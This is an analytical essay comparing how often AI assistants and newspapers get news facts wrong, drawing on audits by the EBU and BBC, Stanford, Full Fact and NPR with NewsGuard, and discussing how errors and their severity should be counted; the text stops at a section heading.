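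The four assistants had similar rates of significant inaccuracy, from 18% to 22%. With quotations excluded, Gemini had the lowest rate, 14%, just below Perplexity's 16%. A reader who saw only Gemini's 76% might wrongly conclude that it got its facts wrong twice as often as the other assistants.

A missing link is a drawback for readers who want to check an AI assistant's answer. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini's response included an answer and a claim that such a widely known fact did not need a link. Counting a missing link against an assistant is odd in a comparison with newspapers, because printed newspapers carry no links and none of the source surveys marked them down for it.

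### Judges with something at stake

The journalists who judged the answers worked for the publishers whose content the assistants were using. The EBU report opens by calling for regulators to act and for publishers to have more control over their material, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Like the people whom newspaper researchers surveyed, the journalists therefore knew the material better than an outsider would and had reasons to complain.

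The organizers hid the assistants' names and gave the journalists written and video briefings, with worked examples of how to tell "some issues" from "significant issues". Staff at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue for evidence and correct classification, and the central team checked the data again.

These checks should have removed careless or unsupported complaints. They were less able to correct for a shared point of view, because the checkers worked for the same organizations as the judges, or for the EBU or the BBC. The checks also focused on significant issues, so they were less likely to catch judges who were too lenient than judges who were too harsh.

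The results suggest that the judges did not fully agree on a standard. On the same 30 questions, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in one set to 67% in another, with about 120 answers in each set. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would rarely push a set below 35% or above 55%. Some of the variation probably reflects how well the assistants handle different languages, but the EBU accepts that organizations likely also interpreted the rating scale differently, which would have contributed.

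After the BBC's first study, The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes, but the second study did neither. Having outsiders re-mark a few hundred answers would have helped, though it would have been a lot of work, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

### The BBC's two rounds

BBC journalists judged the same four assistants twice, starting with answers collected in December 2024 for the BBC's first study. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second, a drop too large to be due to chance.

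It is less clear that the assistants improved by that much. For the second round the organizers had to set the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants. That would make the later figure look better. But the BBC had also moved from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which would tend to hide progress.

The fall to 37% is weak evidence that AI assistants are getting fewer facts wrong. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy at all. The clearer gains were in context, where the rate of problems fell from 22% to 13%, and in separating opinion from fact, where it fell from 12% to 3%.

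### Finding an article and answering a question

The claim that AI search tools are wrong over 60% of the time comes from the Tow Center's March 2025 test. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article. They pasted the excerpts into eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address.

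The queries all asked assistants to identify the source of a news excerpt, rather than to say what had happened in the news. This matters a lot to publishers, who want credit and visitors, but an assistant can fail at it and still inform its users well. In the Stanford audit, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, yet it answered 90% of questions drawn from BBC stories correctly, because other outlets had reported the same facts.

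The 60% figure also doesn't measure how much worse AI tools are than ordinary search. A person using Google would have scored close to 100%, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. Some publishers in the sample also blocked the tools' web crawlers, which caused part of the failure.

As of late 2026, the test is mainly of historical interest because it covered older products such as Grok-2. Its most useful finding for designing a baseline is that the tools seldom declined to answer questions they could not answer correctly, whereas a librarian who could not identify a news excerpt would probably say so.

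### Single facts from the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle news stories that are only hours old. On each of 14 days from 9 February 2026, they collected the top 15 stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 questions per service, each with five options. A typical question was about one detail, such as the city that would host a round of peace talks. Six chatbots answered with web search switched on, and software marked the answers.

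On four of the days, the researchers also changed a detail in some of the English questions to see whether four of the chatbots would notice a false premise.

| Chatbot | Correct, all normal questions | Correct, false-premise questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
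| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The top three scores, 94% to 96%, are impressive for news that broke after the models' training ended, but the chatbots only had to choose among five options. With search switched off, they still got 51% to 61% of the English questions right, compared with 20% for blind guessing. A well-informed person who had not seen the news could presumably do similarly well.

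Without the answer options, the chatbots' accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. It fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 22 for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Grok 4, which would put Grok 4 closer to 82% than 95%. Three AI models graded these open answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them, but no person checked the grading.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Stanford HAI stresses that the chatbots read Hindi fluently. They often answered from an English page with different details, as with the question about merchant mariners. Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may be more likely to return English pages.

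Most errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right material. In 9% of errors, it had the right information but gave its choice in a form the software could not read, which no human marker would call a factual error. In another 8%, it found the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning. Outdated information was the main cause of only 2% of errors, although it was one of the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study. The Stanford questions stated the day's date, which may have helped, and the chatbots were newer. The percentages are rough because the three AI models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on only 55% of them.

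The study graded answers against the BBC story. Suzgun and colleagues corrected four faulty entries in the answer key but left some debatable ones. One story gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres matched a different answer option. In other items, "more than 34%" had become "34%". The effect on the scores is small, but a careful chatbot or journalist could lose marks for being more precise than the BBC.

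The false-premise scores look very bad, and they need the most careful interpretation. One altered question said that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were dead, then asked who was in the group of six survivors. The BBC had described the nine victims. Five of the six answer options described groups that added up to nine people, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch without searching and chosen the sixth, "Insufficient information to answer".

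A chatbot could detect the false premise in a question and still be marked wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but chose the correct option only 46% of the time. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot that points out the mistake gives the user a useful warning, whichever option it then picks. GPT-5's result is harder to excuse because it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues treat these figures as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday use.

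The researchers had hoped to compare the chatbots with human readers but could not run the human tests in real time alongside the AI tests. The audit therefore doesn't show whether journalists would have done better or worse than 95%, or whether they would have caught the false premises.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact has run two separate projects. In one, a trial that began in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were about to check and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, several chatbots accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real.

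Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The questions were also unusually hard, since each concerned a claim plausible enough to spread and doubtful enough to need checking. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection for software developers, which does not behave like the apps most people use. Google added that the models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. The objection to APIs has some merit. It also applies to the Stanford audit, although that audit had web search switched on. It does not apply to the EBU study, which used the consumer versions.

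Full Fact published a more systematic benchmark in October 2026. Its staff asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks, from simple queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They compared the replies with answers they had prepared, and scored factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and avoiding misinformation. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five.

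Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The chatbots made more ordinary mistakes, presenting old figures or policies as current or describing a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A person who relied on such an answer could misjudge what they were entitled to.

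Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks shows whether the answers are stable, but it covers only 22 topics. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how chatbots' answers change from day to day than of how often they are wrong in general.

### Tests of newer systems

AI companies replace their models faster than auditors can publish. By the time the EBU study came out in October 2025, OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT's free users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the models in the Stanford audit have successors too. Recent results vary with the subject. Chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda in the August 2026 test that Huo reported, but they did worse on the American midterm elections that November.

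Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on one of the election tests. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Counting only answers with an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, lowered the rate to 5.9%.

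A few products again strongly affected the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings.

A much higher figure circulated in the same week, from a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the review found basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (Tech Times UK, 2026) attributes what is apparently the same review to the Washington Post, and lists errors including fictional races, misidentified candidates and incorrect congressional districts. The 48% is the worst rate in the review, while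 the 13.9% is an average across seven products. Producing a voter guide is also harder than answering a question about a deadline, because the chatbot has to find the right district and then get every race on the ballot right.

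## Putting human and AI error rates on the same terms

A 45% failure rate for AI assistants' answers and a 61% error rate for newspaper stories do not show that the assistants are more accurate than the press, because the two studies counted different things. The EBU left minor faults out of its 45% but included missing links and thin context. Maier's sources could report a fault as small as a misspelling, and as Porlezza and Russ-Mohl point out, the rate reaches 61% only when subjective errors are included.

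Both studies published enough detail for a reader to change these choices one at a time.

| What counts as a fault | AI answers (EBU) | US newspaper stories (Maier) |
|---|---|---|
| As usually quoted | 45% | 61% |
| Any fault of any kind, however small | 81% | 61% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, however small | 48% | 48% |
| Only serious factual inaccuracies | 17% | Not published |

All three rows cover the same answers and stories, but the assistants look 16 points better than newspapers in the first row, 20 points worse in the second, and level with them in the third.

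The AI figures in the last two rows come from adding up ratings in the appendix to the EBU study. Across the four assistants, journalists rated 464 of the 2,709 answers as significantly inaccurate and another 840 as having minor inaccuracies. That makes 17% with a significant inaccuracy and 48% with an inaccuracy of any size. (The EBU's own figure for significant inaccuracy is 20% because it adds faults in direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately.)

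The last newspaper cell is empty because Maier published severity ratings only as averages. The nearest substitute is the small Irish survey. Porlezza and colleagues report that 3.4% of sources in that survey rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. The assistants' 17% is about five times that figure, but the ratio means little because the Irish sources and the EBU's journalists had different ideas of "serious".

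### Why the matching 48% does not show parity

Parity means an AI error rate no higher than the comparator's, measured in the same way. In the third row, only the severity threshold and the broad kind of error match, so the row doesn't show that AI assistants and newspapers are equally accurate.

Even the kinds of error counted match only roughly. Maier counted misquotations as factual errors, and sources found them in 21% of stories. The AI figure of 48% excludes quotation faults, which journalists rated separately, finding 128 significant and 291 minor ones. If all of these were in answers with no other inaccuracy, the AI rate would rise to 64%. The AI rate including quotation faults is therefore between 48% and 64%, which is probably higher than Maier's rate for factual errors.

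The judges and their standards of accuracy also differed. Sources could judge only the parts of a story they knew about, while an EBU journalist had to check the whole answer against the facts as of the day the assistant wrote it. But the broadcasters double-checked only the significant ratings, and the 840 minor ones make up nearly two-thirds of the 48%.

The tasks also differed, since reporters gather news and assistants restate it. Equal error rates on different tasks don't show equal ability.

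Finally, the match depends on which newspapers and which assistants are compared. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories, and against that baseline the assistants would seem more accurate. The assistants are also out of date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which is itself newer than the model the EBU tested. That reduction can't be applied directly to the 48%, because OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts and a software grader, but today's assistants would very likely do better on the EBU's questions.

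### From claims to whole texts

Even when everything else matches, the share of texts with an error depends on both how many claims each text contains and how often a claim is wrong.

Suppose a fraction *p* of claims are wrong and each text contains *n* claims. A single claim is right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in the next no more or less likely, all *n* claims are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rest of the texts contain at least one error:

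share of texts with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When 2% of claims are wrong, a text of 10 claims contains at least one error 18% of the time and a text of 33 claims does 49% of the time, even though the writer of the longer text is no more careless.

| Claims that are wrong | Texts of 10 claims | Texts of 20 claims | Texts of 33 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 49% |
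| 5% | 40% | 64% | 82% |

These are realistic values for *p*. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart of five models on three tests of long factual answers, gives rates between 0.6% and 5.7% of claims.

The formula also works backward, from the share of stories or answers with an error to the share of claims that are wrong. The same 48% can correspond to very different error rates per claim. If a newspaper story contains 33 claims and 48% of stories have an error, about 2% of claims are wrong. If an AI answer contains 10 claims and 48% of answers have an error, over 6% of claims are wrong. The assistant would then be three times as error-prone per claim as the newspaper. Neither Maier nor the EBU counted claims, so the actual rates per claim are unknown.

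The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is convenient but usually false. A reporter who misunderstands a budget will get several figures wrong in the same story. An assistant that opens a page about the wrong election will get the date, the winner and the turnout wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer texts contain errors than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more of them.

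Newspaper errors seem to cluster. In the table that Stray reproduces, the latest survey found 1.36 errors per story. If those errors had fallen on stories at random, about 74% of stories would have had at least one, but sources found errors in only 61%. All eight surveys back to 1936 show such a gap, ranging from 8 to 24 percentage points. This is partly because long stories collect more errors than short ones and some sources complain about nearly everything. Someone who assumed that errors fall at random and worked backward from the 61% would estimate 0.94 errors per story, about 30% too few.

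AI developers have started to publish both units. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an AI grader with web access checked answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. It recorded the share of claims with any factual error, major or minor, and the share of responses with at least one major error. The results are in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

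| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI could truthfully say that gpt-5-thinking cut errors by 65% or by 78% compared with o3, depending on whether it counted incorrect claims or responses with a major error. The choice of measure also changes the ranking of o3 and GPT-4o. By claims, o3 was very slightly more accurate, but a larger share of its responses contained a major error. The difference is small enough to be chance, and one would also expect it because o3 made more claims per response.

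One error column counts claims with any error and the other counts responses with a major error, so they can't be used to test the formula. At o3's error rate and nearly nine claims per response, about 70% of responses would contain an error if errors were independent. OpenAI reports that 22% contain a major error. Part of the gap could come from errors clustering in the same responses and the rest from responses with only minor errors, but the proportions are unknown. OpenAI's August 2026 update reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one, which are easier to compare.

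The last column is useful because an assistant can lower its error rate by saying less, and an answer of one safe sentence rarely helps anyone. For comparing people with AI, the best main figure is probably errors per hundred claims, reported with the number of correct claims. The share of flawed texts is also worth reporting, because a reader who relies on a single answer wants to know whether it is sound. However, that share is only comparable between texts of similar length.

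### Matching the kinds of error

Counting errors per claim leaves out missing information, the most common subjective complaint in Maier's survey, because an omission is not a claim. Anyone who uses this measure has to count omissions separately or accept a narrower test.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC published alongside their audit, gives a fuller list of AI faults, sorted into 38 types with examples. The table below compares some of these types with the categories in newspaper surveys.

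| Newspaper category | AI category | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | Altered or fabricated quotation | Close, though sources check quotes against memory and auditors check them against the cited page |
| Wrong number, name or location | Fabricated fact, or one that differs from the cited page | Close |
| Wrong job title or number, where the paper used an old one | Outdated fact | Partial |
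| Essential information missing | Missing detail or viewpoint | Close, but a matter of judgment in both |
| Sensationalized story | Added opinion | Partial, since a story can exaggerate without offering an opinion |
| Wrong headline | No counterpart | Most answers have no headline |
| Misspelling | No counterpart | The toolkit has no such category |
| No counterpart | Citation that does not support the claim | Printed stories have no links |
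| No counterpart | Link to a page that does not exist | Printed stories have no links |

The first row is the most promising for a direct comparison. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. A source who found that change in a newspaper would mark it as a misquotation, perhaps a mild one. But the same answer contained two other quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. A newspaper that printed quotations like those would face a scandal, yet invented and reworded quotations would fall into the same category on the newspaper questionnaire.

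Outdated facts are harder to compare fairly. When Canada's CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately repeated a 2023 CBC story, but by 2025 Sweden had joined and NATO had 32 members. The story was correct when it appeared, so no source survey would have counted it as an error. A fair test would judge both the reporter and the assistant by the facts on the day they wrote, which is what the EBU told its journalists to do, and only Copilot's answer would count as wrong. But the old story is still on the web, and a reader who finds it through a search engine could end up with the same false belief.

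Fourteen of the toolkit's 38 error types concern sourcing, and newspaper surveys covered almost none of them. Sourcing errors can overlap with factual ones. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on EU enlargement goals for 2040. No official policy of that name exists either. An auditor should record the missing article and the invented policy as separate errors, and include only the invented policy in a comparison with newspapers, because the missing article has no newspaper counterpart.

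The two lists are hard to match partly because newspaper categories mostly describe which detail is wrong, such as a name, an age or an address. Many of the toolkit's categories instead describe how the mistake happened, such as relying on an old page, inventing something or reasoning badly. Copilot's answer about NATO counts as a wrong number on the newspaper list and an outdated fact on the toolkit's. Labelling every human and AI error both ways would avoid forcing one list into the other.

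There is less research on human errors than one might expect. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) observes that since chatbots arrived, researchers have concentrated on errors specific to AI text. It derives categories of human error from published corrections, then imitates them by replacing words in correct text. This is a practical way to get test material, but its weakness is that it assumes corrections represent human errors in general. Newspapers correct only about 3% of their errors, by Stray's figure, and an editor is more likely to correct a wrong name than a misleading emphasis.

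### How much should a serious error count?

Even when human and AI error rates cover the same kinds of error, a single rate counts a misspelled street name and a false statement of the law equally. Newspaper sources rated severity on a scale of 1 to 7, while the EBU's journalists judged only whether an inaccuracy could materially mislead the reader.

The seven-point scale has no point at which an error becomes materially misleading. Its ratings also come from the people in the stories, so they measure something other than whether readers are misled. Swiss sources gave wrong names the highest average severity of any factual error, 3.6. A wrong name is embarrassing or worse for the person misnamed, but it may do little harm to a reader who has never heard of them. The EBU's test, as written, is about readers, but its journalists also considered the people in the news. For example, ChatGPT told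 the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was overturned, when the police had begun while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator called this materially inaccurate and also materially unfair to the police.

Errors of different severity can be combined by giving each a weight and adding them up, but the choice of weights can change who scores better. In the EBU study, journalists judged 675 answers each from Copilot and Gemini. On general accuracy, Copilot had 124 answers with significant inaccuracies and 182 with minor ones, compared with 94 and 244 for Gemini. The table counts a minor inaccuracy as one point and varies the points for a significant one.

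| Points for a significant inaccuracy | Copilot | Gemini | Fewer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 338 | Copilot |
| 2 | 430 | 432 | Copilot, barely |
| 3 | 554 | 526 | Gemini |
| 10 | 1,422 | 1,184 | Gemini |

The ranking flips when a significant inaccuracy counts for about 2.07 times as much as a minor one. Most people would probably set the weight well above that, which favours Gemini. Someone who just counts flawed answers is implicitly using a weight of 1.

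Counting severity as well as frequency also changes which country's papers look worse. Swiss sources called 21.0% of stories sensationalized and American sources 18.3%, so the Swiss papers did worse by frequency. But American sources rated the fault more severe, at 3.2 on average compared with 2.7 for the Swiss. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 58.6 for the American papers and 56.7 for the Swiss. This calculation assumes that a fault rated 6 is twice as bad as one rated 3, and that Swiss and American sources use the scale in the same way. There is no good evidence for either assumption.

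An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators checked summaries by ten AI models, all long superseded, for statements that the source text did not support. They labelled some of these additions "benign" because they were true or sensible and a reader might welcome them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten when only unwanted additions counted, and tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones counted as well. A model that adds helpful background looks worse under a strict rule than under a looser one, and the same would be true of a reporter.

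### Who should set the weights?

Everyone who has judged errors so far has had some reason to weigh them in a particular way. Sources care about their own reputations, and AI companies would like most errors to be minor. Broadcasters are especially sensitive to mistakes attributed to them. In 288 of the 464 answers with significant inaccuracies, the EBU's journalists reported that the assistant had misrepresented their own organization's content. Their concern is reasonable, since in BBC research cited in the EBU study, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. But harm to a broadcaster is different from harm to a reader, so evaluations should score the two separately.

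If the goal is to learn whether readers are well served, the weights should reflect what a reader might do or believe because of each error. Perplexity told Czech Radio that the law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia, but no law there regulates it. That answer could lead a couple to abandon a plan. Gemini said it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, not just to sell them, which could have made a reader worry needlessly about being prosecuted. A checker looking only at the text would have no way to measure either error as larger than a wrong date.

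A panel of ordinary readers, advised by a lawyer or doctor where needed, could rate such consequences without knowing whether a person or an AI made the mistake. The panel should settle the weights before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to justify weights that favour one's own side. Panel members will still disagree. Bao and colleagues found that their annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases but much less on borderline ones. Auditors should therefore publish the number of errors at each level of severity, as the EBU did, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. Readers can then work out the ranking for themselves, whether they think a significant error is ten times as bad as a minor one or only twice as bad.

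### Are AI errors harder to notice?

AI errors could deserve more weight than human ones if they are harder to notice, because an error does more harm when the reader misses it. Many of the EBU's journalists believed that AI errors are harder to notice. Georgia's GPB complained that the assistants imitate the confident tone and structure of a polished news article, so users may not question what they read. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions, which included some that broadcasters had added. A BBC judge said of one Gemini answer that a good journalist would have explained the limits of what was known.

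The worst example is an error that can lead the reader to give up a true belief. Two NASA astronauts had spent over nine months on the International Space Station instead of a planned eight days. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why they had been stuck, it denied that this had happened and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

Readers may also be less wary of AI errors. In the BBC's research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge chatbot answers, concludes that fluent language and the presence of citations can hide factual mistakes from human evaluators. The citation finding is worrying because links are supposed to make an answer easier to check.

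Even people looking for AI errors miss some. Most of Bao and colleagues' annotators specialized in detecting unsupported statements, and they had software that highlighted relevant passages. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose sharply only after they discussed their differences. When OpenAI asked people to check claims its AI grader had already assessed, they and the grader agreed on 75%. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Bao and colleagues chose unusually difficult cases, and OpenAI was evaluating its own tool, but both results suggest that human judges undercount AI errors.

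Readers miss most newspaper errors too, so none of this shows that AI errors are harder to notice than human ones. Almost nobody except the person misquoted can spot a misquotation, for example. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 1999 American survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents said they saw factual errors in their newspaper at least once a week, not counting spelling and grammar. At the rate Maier found, someone who reads five local stories a day, six days a week, would come across about 14 stories with a factual error every week. Over three-quarters of respondents evidently noticed fewer than one a week.

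Some AI errors are also easier to spot than the errors newspapers print. A human editor would almost certainly have caught the contradiction in Copilot's answer about Pope Francis.

Research on whether people can recognize AI writing measures a different skill from spotting factual errors, though it is often cited in this argument. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reviews an experiment in which untrained people did no better than chance at identifying text by GPT-3, an early language model, and reached only 55% after training. A reader who doesn't recognize that a chatbot wrote a passage may still know that its figure for the local population is wrong.

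A fairly simple test could show whether AI errors are harder to notice than human ones. Researchers could plant the same wrong number in a reporter's answer and an assistant's answer of equal length, show each to readers without naming the writer, and count how many object. Repeating the test with the writers named would show whether readers' trust in the writer affects the result. Until someone does this, auditors have no good basis for giving AI errors extra weight on the grounds that they are harder to notice.

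## Choosing the human comparator

Anyone building a baseline has to decide whose errors to count, even after settling what an error is. There are five plausible comparators.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The original article | Would the user have learned more from the story behind the answer? | The user might never have found it |
| A journalist using the same sources in a set time | Does the assistant match a professional at this task? | Few users have a journalist to ask |
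| A specialist with ample time | How close does the assistant come to the best possible answer? | Nobody can get such an answer in seconds |
| An ordinary reader with a search engine | Does the assistant leave its users better informed? | Results depend on who searches and how hard they try |
| The search results page alone | Does the assistant pass on fewer falsehoods than a search engine? | A page has no beliefs, so someone has to guess what a reader would take from it |

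The specialist is usually more useful for writing the answer key than as a baseline for the assistant. The original article is often the answer key, as in the Stanford audit, and in that case it can't be marked wrong. For most arguments about AI and news, that leaves a choice between the journalist and the ordinary reader.

### What would the user have done otherwise?

The argument for comparing a chatbot with an ordinary reader is that someone who asks the chatbot would otherwise have looked for the answer another way, so the chatbot helps or harms them only to the extent that it does better or worse than that alternative.

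Suppose 100 people ask an assistant a news question and 20 get a wrong answer. Without the assistant, 60 of them would have used a search engine, and 18 of those would have got a wrong answer. Ten would have read a newspaper story, and one of those would have been misled. The other 30 would not have looked for an answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 51 | 19 | 30 |
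| With the assistant | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The error rate among people who get an answer falls from 27% to 20%, but one more person is misinformed, and far more people learn the truth. An auditor needs all three figures to judge whether an assistant does good.

The top row is hard to fill in with real numbers. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. Over the previous four weeks, 54% had relied on television for political information, 36% on social media, 29% on internet search, 27% on newspapers and 9% on chatbots. But these figures describe the whole electorate, and chatbot users may have different habits.

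For some users, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. Nearly one in four Americans say they have used AI in place of one, according to *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*, the Columbia Journalism Review's article on the Tow Center test. Others use both. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots around disinformation, two participants got a general overview from the chatbot and then checked facts on the web. Comparing the chatbot's answer with a web search would misdescribe what they did, because they would have searched anyway.

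Luettgau and colleagues kept AI out of their search condition but acknowledge that most search engines now offer AI summaries. Someone who searches the web may therefore read an AI answer. An auditor can hide the summaries to measure people working without AI, or leave them in to measure what people now do. Both baselines are legitimate, but only the second measures what a user would gain by switching to a chatbot today.

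Researchers can directly test what people would do without a chatbot by recruiting regular users, blocking the chatbot for a random half of them, and recording where they go instead. That would be more reliable than asking them to guess.

### When the AI does newsroom work

The same reasoning favours a professional comparator when an editor is deciding whether to use AI. The editor would otherwise give the work to a member of staff, so it matters little whether the AI makes fewer errors than a member of the public who has five minutes for the task.

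The right member of staff to use as a comparator depends on the job. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes a workshop where 23 journalists identified six main uses for AI: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarizing, converting content between forms, background research and fact-checking. A news researcher would be a sensible comparator for background research, but a fact-checker may have years of practice and be free to phone people. The workshop did not measure how well journalists do these tasks.

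Scores on one newsroom task may not carry over to another that sounds similar. In CJR's tests, GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a photo's location. Journalists' skills are probably just as uneven, so a newsroom should test the people who currently do the job on the specific task it wants done.

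The comparison should use work at the same stage. An editor has usually worked on a published article but not on an assistant's raw answer. If a newsroom plans to edit the AI's drafts, the fair comparison is between edited AI copy and edited human copy.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a foreign propaganda test that used the search results page as its comparator. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by people, describes the design. NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR sent the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, which produced 180 chatbot responses, 120 first pages of results and 62 AI summaries.

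One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots identified the false premise.

| | Number | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 180 | 12 | 7% |
| Search results pages | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| AI summaries above results | 62 | More often than the pages | Above 15%, below 50% |

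A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 33 responses neither debunked a story nor failed. A results page failed only if all its relevant links offered false information. This rule is lenient because a page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass, even though a reader might click on a false one.

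Abu-Fadel gives no exact rate for the AI summaries. They failed more often than the ordinary links but still debunked most of the stories, so they failed between 10 and 30 times. The average again hides large differences between products. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those.

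A few unusually hard questions could account for much of the gap between 7% and 15%, because all the responses came from the same 30 questions. If the responses had been independent, chance would produce a gap that large only 2% or 3% of the time. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many responses classed as failures still gave useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair if someone uses the test to estimate how often search misleads people in general.

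The false stories were also ones that NewsGuard had already identified. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which AI models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Chatbots might therefore do worse on a falsehood that is an hour old. Their answers also change as debunkings appear online, so NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit a few weeks later will probably give different results.

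Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that if three-quarters of students got such questions right with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic." His comparison is hypothetical, since no students took the test.

### Is a results page a fair stand-in for a person?

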